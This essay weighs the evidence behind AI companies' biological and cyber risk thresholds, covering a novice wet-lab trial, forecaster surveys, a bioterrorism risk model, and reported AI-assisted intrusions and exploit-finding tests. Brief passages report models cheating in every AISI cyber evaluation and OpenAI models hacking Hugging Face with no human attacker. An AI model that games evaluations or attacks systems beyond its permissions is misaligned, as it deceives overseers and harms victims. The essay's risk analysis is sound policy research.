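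The trial would probably have missed even a near doubling of the success rate, so accelerationists cannot cite it as proof that AI gives novices no help. But the AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, so people who fear AI-assisted weapons cannot assume that a larger trial would have found such a doubling. The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models transformed what a beginner could do in eight weeks. On that evidence, Anthropic probably activated its safeguards for Opus 4 before the model could give novices a large advantage in the laboratory, but whether it could give them a smaller one is still unknown.

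More than half of the internet group, who had neither a mentor nor AI, also managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners. Biologists usually learn to do this from a mentor, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. The result contradicts the assumption, common among sceptics, that beginners need a mentor to learn such work.

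### What the forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the trial. It asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) to forecast the trial's results. The median forecast across all 77 people was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. These forecasts were nearly twice the actual success rate for the internet group and about five times the actual rate for the AI group.

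The superforecasters' median forecasts, 8% and 16%, were the most accurate, and the virologists', 30% and 40%, were the least. Much of the virologists' error was in predicting how well beginners would do without AI, and they expected a smaller proportional gain from AI than the superforecasters did. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain.

This is good evidence for part of the accelerationist case. Experts on biological risk had overestimated how much novices would be helped by models that already beat virologists on written tests. A developer that relied on such experts to judge its models in 2025 would probably have overestimated the danger.

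The same survey asked for the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results, and their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The change was small for such a surprising result, but most of the risk they had in mind may never have depended on novices with chatbots, since the total also includes laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists.

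The forecasters also said that their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. This is close to the testable hypothesis that Andreessen asked for in 2023 from people who fear AI, because they specified an experiment and, in advance, how far each result should move opinion. The experiment would not test the outbreak forecast itself, which will remain a matter of judgement whatever the trial finds.

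After seeing the results, most forecasters also lowered their expectations for later trials. They predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These figures are cautious given how quickly models were improving, and Parry and colleagues point out that benchmark scores have tended to rise faster than forecasters expect.

### Why the models did not help more

Participants with AI sent it an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of sickly cells or an unfamiliar machine is an obvious thing to ask about. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped. Four hours of training in how to use chatbots may not have been enough, but those who used AI more heavily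 were not significantly better at growing cells, so practice alone might not have made much difference.

Beginners also have trouble recognising wrong answers, and the models gave many. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' chats and notebooks. The reanalysis focused on one part of the DNA task, choosing the right pieces and a suitable method before starting any practical work.

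In the AI group, 12 people completed the task, and only 29 had both the right pieces and a workable method in their final attempt. The success rate in the practical part could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29). The original records gave a rate of 21% (12 of 56) because they counted everyone who had requested the correct pieces, which made it look as though nearly all the failures happened at the bench. But many of those 56 people had requested both right and wrong pieces, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones.

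This weakens the argument that a chatbot cannot help because the real obstacle is tacit knowledge. Some novices failed because of bad advice, which better models can correct. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. They expect later trials to find a larger benefit, but they tested only the newer models' answers, not people working from them. The 29 may also have been more capable than the others to begin with. Most of them failed even with the right design, so practical skill was an obstacle too.

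Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn biosecurity specialists against relying too heavily on people's lack of laboratory experience. The results for growing cells support their warning, but those for the full set of core tasks do not, because about 94% of participants failed to complete the set in a laboratory that someone else had built and stocked.

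### The Los Alamos pilot

The results of an earlier and much smaller study slightly favoured AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Each person had two attempts at making bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task that took about three days.

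Three of the five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. After the second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished. A chemical test confirmed the protein in samples from three people with AI and two without it. Experts had offered help to anyone who was stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results consistent with uplift but acknowledge that they had too few participants to establish it.

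The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In early sessions, volunteers using a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice kept getting instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. They found this distracting and went back to written instructions. The o1 model mostly avoided this problem, but some users said its long answers slowed them down.

The researchers concluded from this experience that studies of uplift should stop aiming for statistical significance and instead record in detail where people get stuck and why. Later work on the Active Site notebooks showed that such records are valuable. But they can't replace a measured difference between groups when a developer decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

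### What the trials leave out

The Active Site trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. It was easier partly because participants had equipment, materials and a safe place to work, all of which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Participants also worked on mostly separate tasks and never had to join them into one process. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the harmless virus they produced is generally simpler to build than influenza. A beginner would therefore probably find a real weapon much harder to make.

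On the other hand, Active Site did not let participants take longer than eight weeks, study at night, ask questions on internet forums or recruit a more experienced friend, all of which an attacker could do. The trial also could not measure whether AI helps people obtain materials or set up a laboratory, because Active Site had done both for them. It could therefore understate how much AI helps novices, even if it overstates how often they would succeed.

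The trial is also limited by the age of the models it tested. In a commentary for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. He proposes running such a trial every six months to check whether the quicker tests that developers use on each new model are still a good guide. This would suit models that stay on a company's own servers, where the company can tighten the safeguards after a worrying result, but not models that anyone can download, since nobody can recall them.

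By early December 2026, no research group had published a controlled laboratory trial with models newer than those of August 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, may have relevant results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, mentions research on how AI use affects laboratory success and says more findings will follow. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's finding from internal studies that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with access to AI. This does not show uplift without the success rate of a control group, because novices can succeed at some laboratory tasks without AI, as most of Active Site's novices did when growing cells.

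The institute did publish one comparison in which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a workable plan for recreating a virus. Its staff confirmed in a laboratory that some AI-written plans work, but the comparison didn't test whether the non-experts could carry them out. An odds ratio of 4.7 also doesn't mean that success was 4.7 times as likely. For instance, if 30% of the internet group had succeeded, about 67% of the AI group would have.

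Nobody has published a controlled trial of how much AI helps trained scientists in the laboratory, either. This may be the more important gap, because a scientist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, and so may benefit from a model well before a novice does. If so, a developer that waits for novices to succeed will notice the danger late. But there are far more novices than trained biologists, so even a small benefit to novices could add more potential attackers. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons and OpenAI's Critical level both concern help for experts or work beyond most experts, and the novice trials provide very little evidence about either.

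The nearest evidence is a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT on ordinary research, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The report found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. This fits the results for novices, but the finding did not come from a controlled trial and did not concern weapons.

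Righetti expects trials with experts to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the work is new, and research with possible military uses needs closer supervision. Experts also differ from one another much more than beginners do, so two small groups could be badly matched. Researchers could reduce that problem by giving each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and comparing that expert's two results.

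## How large a risk would a biological threshold mark?

A laboratory trial can show that more beginners succeed with AI, but not how many more people would die as a result. That also depends on how many people could attempt an attack, how many would want to, and whether the virus would spread. Few researchers have tried to estimate all of these factors together. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, did so before the trial's results came out. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how much a given gain in the laboratory would raise the risk from lone attackers, defined as individuals or groups of up to five people with no state or terrorist organisation directing them.

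Righetti counted only epidemics, defined as outbreaks of a transmissible disease that kill more than 10,000 people within three years. The estimate leaves out states, larger groups, anthrax and chemical weapons, so he treats it as a lower bound on the total biological risk. He used to work for Open Philanthropy, which has funded GovAI, where he wrote the report. Accelerationists would therefore place him inside the movement they distrust. But he published his inputs and an online calculator, so a sceptic can replace any number and see how the estimate changes.

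### Six numbers multiplied together

Righetti multiplies six quantities:

- Actors are people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment, which he puts at roughly $10,000 to $100,000.
- The laboratory success rate is the share of them who could make a known virus if they had working equipment and no police to worry about.
- The operational success rate is the share of those people who would also get past the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection.
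- The radicalisation rate is the chance that a person spends at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus in order to cause an epidemic.
- Escalation is the chance that a released virus goes on to kill more than 10,000 people.
- Damages are the number of deaths if it does.

He then asks what would change if AI crossed two thresholds he sets. AI would cross the first if a randomised trial found that it raised the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. It would cross the second if it helped such graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts scored at 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory", on the scale from RAND's 2023 exercise. The table gives his values before and after AI crosses both thresholds, assuming no new safeguards.

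| | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Graduates in science, technology, engineering or maths | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Radicalisation, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |
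| Escalation | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The values in the operational row are the share of people who get through, although Righetti's summary tables label them as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". His text defines the quantity that way and gives biologists the higher figure because they can offer more plausible reasons for what they buy. This reading also comes closer to his estimate that 89,000 people worldwide could make and use a virus today. It gives about 124,000, whereas treating the values as the share caught gives about 306,000.

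That total consists of 20,000 biologists (150,000 × 20% × 67%), 52,000 graduates (20 million × 1% × 26%) and 52,000 other people. Multiplying each group by its radicalisation rate gives about 0.008 serious attempts a year by people able to succeed, or about one every 120 years. A fifth of those would cause epidemics, so the annual chance of an epidemic is about 0.16%.

After the trigger, the number of capable people rises to about 1.1 million, and the annual chance of an epidemic rises to about 1.1%. The risk grows less than the number of capable people because most of the newly capable people are not biologists, and Righetti thinks biologists are more likely to try. Biologists account for about three-quarters of the risk before the trigger, while graduates account for 60% of it afterwards.

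### Medians, averages and what the reviewers thought

Righetti's published results differ slightly from these products because he gave each input a range, drew random values from those ranges 100,000 times, and reported the median result. In the table below, the figures in brackets are 90% ranges for Righetti. For the reviewers, they are the median low and median high estimates.

| | Before | After the trigger |
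|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The gap between the simple product and the published figure is larger for deaths. A 0.16% chance of 2.5 million deaths comes to 4,000 a year, twice the published 2,000. The 2.5 million is an average raised by a few enormous epidemics, while the middle value of Righetti's range (100,000 to 10 million) is nearer one million. "Expected deaths" normally means an average, but his headline figures are medians. If his results are skewed in the way such estimates usually are, the averages would be roughly four times as high. A government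 that cares about the average number of lives lost should therefore treat 14,000 as a low estimate under his assumptions.

The before and after ranges overlap a great deal, but much of the uncertainty is about things that affect both figures, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic. If that number is ten times lower than Righetti thinks, both risks fall tenfold and the second is still about seven times the first. The overlap therefore doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

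The reviewers were six specialists and five superforecasters. Righetti included specialists with differing published views, but he recruited them for convenience and showed everyone a draft with his own estimates, so their agreement with him is only partly independent. The six specialists on their own were less alarmed, and their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000.

Righetti also checked his results against an earlier survey he had helped to run, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). Its 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters had not seen his figures. On the closest comparable question, their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to about 2%, though this included epidemics that start with laboratory accidents. The two groups of forecasters therefore fall on either side of Righetti's estimate.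 This offers some reassurance that he isn't an outlier, but he and the forecasters were all guessing at much the same unknowns.

### Is that "severe harm"?

Righetti values the added risk at about $100 billion a year by multiplying 12,000 extra deaths a year by $8.75 million, a figure based on what American government agencies will spend to prevent one death. An appendix to his report lists $3 million as the preferred worldwide value, which would reduce the total to $36 billion. The reviewers' medians imply 6,000 extra deaths, or about $50 billion at the American value.

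Righetti concludes that his trigger would meet OpenAI's standard for severe harm, which he summarises as $100 billion. But OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The $100 billion does not meet the economic criterion, because it is a monetary value placed on lives and is less than hundreds of billions.

The deaths fit the first part better, but not exactly. OpenAI's definition describes how bad a harm is when it happens, whereas 12,000 deaths a year is an average over many years, nearly all of them without an attack. Every epidemic in Righetti's calculation kills more than 10,000 people, so each would be severe with or without AI. AI changes the probability of an epidemic, and OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how much added probability is too much. Someone still has to decide whether an extra 0.9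 percentage points a year is worth preventing, and what to give up to prevent it.

In his instructions to reviewers, Righetti put the chance of a natural pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 at about 1% a year. Crossing his trigger would add a similar yearly chance of an epidemic, though the typical epidemic would be much smaller. He thinks this calls for targeted safeguards that leave most scientific uses alone, and he compares them to making seat belts compulsory instead of banning cars. He describes today's risk as much smaller than other public health priorities.

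His figures are higher for a further threshold, at which AI could also help experts design a virus likely to spread as COVID-19 did. He estimates a 1.3% annual chance of an epidemic and 52,000 expected deaths. This threshold is closest to Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons and OpenAI's Critical level. Nearly all of the increase comes from assuming that the average epidemic would kill 10 million people instead of 2.5 million. Some reviewers doubted this assumption. One argued that scientists could develop a vaccine sooner if they knew the virus's sequence from the start.

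### Which numbers come from records?

Only two of the six inputs rest mainly on records. Righetti estimated the number of actors from American degree statistics, household wealth data and several methods of extrapolating to the whole world. He took the number of deaths from studies of natural epidemics, one of which goes back to 1600, as a substitute for data on deliberate ones, because nobody has ever deliberately caused an epidemic of this kind. Even with these records, the average depends heavily on whether it includes events with more than 100 million deaths. Excluding them lowers most of the averages from between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

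When Righetti chose the laboratory success rate, he relied almost entirely on judgement because he knew of no public study of how well non-experts perform such work. He found one published estimate, in which 12 experts put novices' chance of success at 0 to 5%. He also borrowed error rates from other occupations. For example, surgeons make a mistake in about 3% of operations, and someone with the same error rate at each of 14 hard steps would complete them all 65% of the time (0.97¹⁴). Surgeons are trained for their work, so a calculation like this is weak evidence of how beginners would perform.

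To estimate the chance of operational success, Righetti looked at other difficult crimes. Thieves succeeded in 18 of 23 sophisticated heists, while only two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured their target. These cases support almost any figure between 6% and 78%. His figure for graduates is 50% in the text, 33% in the summary and 26% in the main table. The highest is about twice the lowest, a small discrepancy compared with the uncertainty in the rest of the calculation.

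The chance of escalation combines a 40% chance that a known virus could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks the right one and an 80% chance that it then causes an epidemic. These multiply to 16%, which he rounds up to 20%. The forecasters he surveyed had split into two camps on whether a suitable virus is known. He relied largely on private conversations with experts and withheld the details because they might help an attacker. 1a3orn complained about this kind of secret evidence in 2023. The secrecy is easier to defend here, but outsiders can't check the estimate, and every result rises or falls in proportion to it.

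### How many people want to cause an epidemic?

The radicalisation rate is the weakest input, and the results depend heavily on it. One database lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins. If half of them had science degrees, as the partial records suggest, the rate among graduates is about 0.01 per million a year. Few of those people were trying to start an epidemic. Plots against presidents give a rate nearer 0.1 per million. Righetti settled on 0.03 for graduates, with a range of 0.003 to 0.3.

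If Righetti's rates hold across each whole group, about 2.6 people a year worldwide spend a month or more trying to make an epidemic virus. That would be nearly 80 people over 30 years, almost all of whom failed without being recorded. Some attempts certainly go unrecorded. Righetti counts about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, but some specialists told him there were really more than ten attempts a year. Even so, his estimate implies many more would-be attackers than anyone has documented.

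In an appendix to the same report, Righetti averages two methods and concludes that a given person has about a one-in-a-billion chance of seriously pursuing such an attack in a year, one-thirtieth of the rate he uses for graduates. If we apply that figure to everyone without a doctorate and, like him, double it after the trigger, the annual risk would rise from about 0.12% to 0.28%. Some reviewers objected that people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, and others that they were more likely.

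The trigger also accounts for only roughly a third of the predicted increase. If the only change is that 11% of graduates succeed in the laboratory instead of 1%, the annual risk rises from 0.16% to about 0.47%. The rest of the increase comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI would also double biologists' success, make everyone else ten times as capable, and encourage twice as many people without doctorates to try. These side effects are plausible, since a tool that helps graduates would presumably help others too, and people are more likely to attempt something that looks achievable, but a trial of science graduates would not measure them. The trigger's requirement for satisfactory attack plans doesn't affect the calculation, because Righetti leaves operational success unchanged.

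### Nine deaths in fifty years

An accelerationist could fairly question Righetti's baseline of 2,000 expected deaths a year when bioterrorism has killed so few people. Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from bioterrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019, five of them from the anthrax letters of 2001. That averages about 0.18 deaths a year, less than a ten-thousandth of his baseline.

The two figures can both be right, because Righetti's average comes almost entirely from the risk of an epidemic attack, which has not happened. If the annual chance of such an attack were 0.15%, there would be a 93% chance of 50 years without one. Even at 1% a year, the chance would be about 60%. Fifty years without an attack are strong evidence only against an annual risk of about 6% or more. The relevant record is also shorter than 50 years, since the methods for building viruses from their genetic sequence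 have become widespread only in the past two decades or so.

However, the same reasoning would apply equally to a figure of 0.015%, or one ten times smaller again. It explains why there is no record, but it doesn't show that the risk is large. Evidence for the size of the risk has to come from the separate steps, some of which leave traces. If many people wanted to cause epidemics and lacked only the skill, investigators should occasionally find failed attempts. Historians have found some terrorists who tried to obtain biological weapons, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, but very few who sought a disease that spreads between people. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which are less likely to kill their own supporters.

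The historical record is therefore better evidence about motives than about catastrophes. It gives accelerationists good grounds to argue for a lower radicalisation rate, but not for zero risk. Righetti answers that lone attackers may care less about whom they kill, and that people who might have chosen a virus in the past lacked the means, but nobody can test this until the means are easier to get.

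### Has AI reached the trigger?

The best available check on Righetti's trigger is the Active Site trial, which gave novices eight weeks to work on harmless laboratory tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The best estimate is therefore that AI lowered the completion rate by 1.4 percentage points, whereas the trigger requires a 10-point increase.

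The trial does not entirely rule out a gain of that size. The upper limit for the ratio between the groups was 2.62, and multiplying the internet group's 6.6% by 2.62 gives about 17%, a gain of 10 to 11 points. But this calculation treats the 6.6% as exact, although it reflects only five successes. The interval for the difference between the groups allows for error in both and has an upper limit of 6.9 points, so the models of mid-2025 probably had not reached the trigger.

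The comparison is rough because the trial and the trigger concern different tasks and different people. Righetti's imagined trial would have 100 graduates spend three months making a live virus from start to finish, with $100,000 to buy materials. Most of Active Site's participants were still undergraduates, and they worked on separate, simpler tasks in an already stocked laboratory. A gain on those tasks might shrink or vanish over the whole process. But graduates with more time might make better use of AI, and Righetti specified the best models of early 2026, not those of the previous summer.

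Even if AI clearly raised the success rate in such a trial by 10 points, it might not raise attackers' success rate by 10 points. Righetti estimates that each time the required effort doubles, about half of the people still trying give up. Of those who put in one month, roughly a third would last three months and 8% would last a year. Trial participants, however, are paid to keep coming. When he adds all 10 points to the success rate for graduates in general, he in effect assumes either that attackers are as persistent as paid participants or that the persistent ones gain much more than 10 points. His analysis suggests that AI would have to help people who give up within three to six months, which he calls a comparatively high bar.

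The second half of the trigger is also unsettled. RAND's internet-only teams scored an average of about 3.5 out of 9 for their plans, and its teams with chatbots did no better. The later written trials by Anthropic and Amazon used different marking schemes, so we can't tell from their results whether newer models would raise a plan's score to 7.

The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected a weaker link between laboratory success and catastrophe than Righetti did. They said a 20-point gain in a repeat of the trial, twice his trigger, would add only 0.4 percentage points to their estimate of outbreak risk, less than half his increase. However, they were judging larger outbreaks than he was and included accidents.

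Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI specifies how many more people must succeed before a model has crossed its first biological threshold. "Significantly help" could mean a gain of two percentage points or of 20. On Righetti's baseline figures, a two-point gain among graduates alone would raise the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.16% to about 0.22%. A model can therefore cross the threshold even if the risk it adds is a small fraction of Righetti's headline estimate.

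## What evidence stands behind the cyber thresholds?

Spies and criminals have been using AI to break into computers since at least 2025, so supporters of the cyber thresholds can point to observed harm when an accelerationist asks for it. The case for the biological thresholds depends on tests and estimates, because nobody has started an epidemic with a chatbot's help. Most of the detailed evidence on cyber misuse, however, comes from Anthropic, which sees only what people do with its own models.

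OpenAI's High level for cyberattack covers two abilities: running whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, and finding and exploiting useful flaws in software. The incidents mostly concern running operations. The evidence about software flaws comes largely from Claude Mythos Preview.

### A spying campaign in 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It banned the accounts, warned those affected and worked with the authorities.

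Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. But the share of work an AI does doesn't measure uplift, because a state that can hire skilled hackers might have broken into the same companies without Claude, only more slowly or with a bigger staff.

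Claude's results were also unreliable. They included passwords that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check them. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The attackers stole login details and internal data, but Anthropic did not say how much. It named no victims and published no technical traces that outside investigators could look for. Senator Chris Murphy nevertheless called for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, Yann LeCun, a founder of modern deep learning, accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare people into accepting rules that would disadvantage open models. It was reasonable to distrust a report that nobody outside Anthropic could check. However, the attackers had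 used a closed model with safeguards, so the case is a poor argument for restricting open ones.

### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists the main cyber cases, all reported by Anthropic, along with any outside support it cites.

| Attackers | Targets and damage | What the AI did | Outside support |
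|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking group, probably state espionage | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. Mail stolen from at least eight, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency. | Worked at every stage, while people mainly refined its instructions | Microsoft described one of the methods in July 2026. Other public reporting links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known espionage group. |
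| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Over a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Data on about 200 client organisations of another firm. | Nearly all the work in a 34-hour theft of access tokens covering more than 40 organisations | None cited |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted. Student data and citizens' home addresses stolen. | Searched for new software flaws around the clock, with over a dozen possible finds in a month | None cited |
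| Russian-speaking criminals | 26 gigabytes from one victim, for which they wanted $1.5 million to $2.5 million. About 30 AI companies attacked in four days. | Looked for weaknesses and tried them out without supervision | None cited |
| One French-speaking political activist | About 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions. At least four websites breached. | Helped to write the tools, and carried out reconnaissance | None cited |

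These cases refute the claim that no observed harm supports concern about AI and cyberattack. They do not refute the narrower claim that no observed harm has been severe by OpenAI's standard, because none of the damage comes close to it. The attackers also did not need the most capable models. All of these groups used ordinary versions of Claude, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models.

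How much the AI added is harder to establish. Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an attack, without a control group. It believes that a year earlier, campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators. This claim is most persuasive for the lone activist and the students, and least for the Russian group, which presumably had other resources. But lone hackers were stealing large databases long before chatbots existed, so even the activist may not have needed Claude.

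Anthropic also chose these cases because they were unusual, so they can't show how common such attacks are. It separately studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that the most common use was offensive tooling such as malware, found in 67.3% of the accounts (about 560). This is good evidence that many people want AI for this purpose, but it doesn't show how many of them broke into anything.

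Outsiders have more evidence to examine than they did in 2025. Anthropic published technical traces from several of the 2026 cases, which other security teams can search for in their own records. Microsoft's account of one method shows that a second company had seen part of the Russian operation. Most victims remain anonymous. In another 2026 intrusion, OpenAI's own models hacked Hugging Face with no human attacker, so that case is better evidence about autonomy than about misuse.

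### The model Anthropic held back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw to attack a system. One of the flaws, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other findings.

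Anthropic asked its models to write exploits for Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in the next version. Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier in the year, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for these tasks and attributed the new abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

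Outsiders could check very little of the evidence at the time. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published digital fingerprints of some of the withheld documents, which will let readers confirm later that Anthropic has not changed the documents.

Newton Cheng, who leads Anthropic's cyber testing, told AI News that the company did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. This was the year's best-known decision to restrict a model on cyber grounds, and no threshold required it, because Anthropic's framework has none for cyberattack. An accelerationist can fairly conclude that companies can be cautious without thresholds, though a safety advocate can reply that nothing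 in the framework would have stopped Anthropic from making the model generally available.

### Tests with nobody defending

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), was the first detailed outside assessment of the model. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level security puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

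The simulated company had no staff watching for intruders, none of the defensive software that real companies often run, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone gave it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model could therefore pass AISI's test and still fall short of OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns hardened targets.

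It also failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, though only because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers along the way. A newer version completed that simulation a month later. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes AISI's results for the newer version, which succeeded in six of ten attempts on the company network and three of ten on the industrial system. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on the company network could easily be chance. The industrial result is more informative, because a single success shows that a model can complete the task.

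AISI has twice revised its view of how fast these abilities are growing. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. This raised the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, although AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations, which is one reason to treat all these scores with caution.

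### Eight small models and one known flaw

Two days after the announcement, LeCun dismissed the "Mythos drama" as "BS from self-delusion", as NewsX reported. He was replying to a post from AISLE, a security company whose experiment became the sceptics' main evidence. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, describes how AISLE isolated the function containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased in the FreeBSD operating system, then gave it to eight cheaper models, most of them open. All eight spotted the flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

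This shows less than it seems to, because AISLE had already done the searching. An attacker starts with a codebase that may contain hundreds of thousands of files and must work out where to look, notice the flaw, confirm it is real and build a working exploit. The small models only noticed the flaw, in code that was already suspect. Fort acknowledges that the experiments do not show that open models can find and weaponise the flaw unaided.

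A critic then asked what the models would do with the repaired version of the function. AISLE tried six of them, three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Only one model was right every time on both versions. False alarms matter in a search because someone has to sort through them. If ten of a program's 10,000 functions contain a serious flaw, a model that catches all ten but wrongly flags 5% of the others will produce about 500 false alarms.

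The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One open model recovered the whole chain of reasoning, but another declared the code safe. When AISLE asked the models how they would overcome the main practical obstacle to exploiting the FreeBSD flaw, none found Mythos Preview's solution. Several suggested alternatives that looked plausible, but AISLE didn't test them.

AISLE, which sells a rival system for finding flaws, later answered part of the objection. For Fort's *System Over Model*, it ran cheap models over the entire core of FreeBSD and OpenBSD, without choosing the code for them, and they found real flaws. In June, Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* counted three publicly recorded FreeBSD flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle. Anthropic's lead in finding flaws was therefore probably smaller than its announcement suggested. But Anthropic's main worry was the model's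 ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, and AISLE's experiments did not test that ability.

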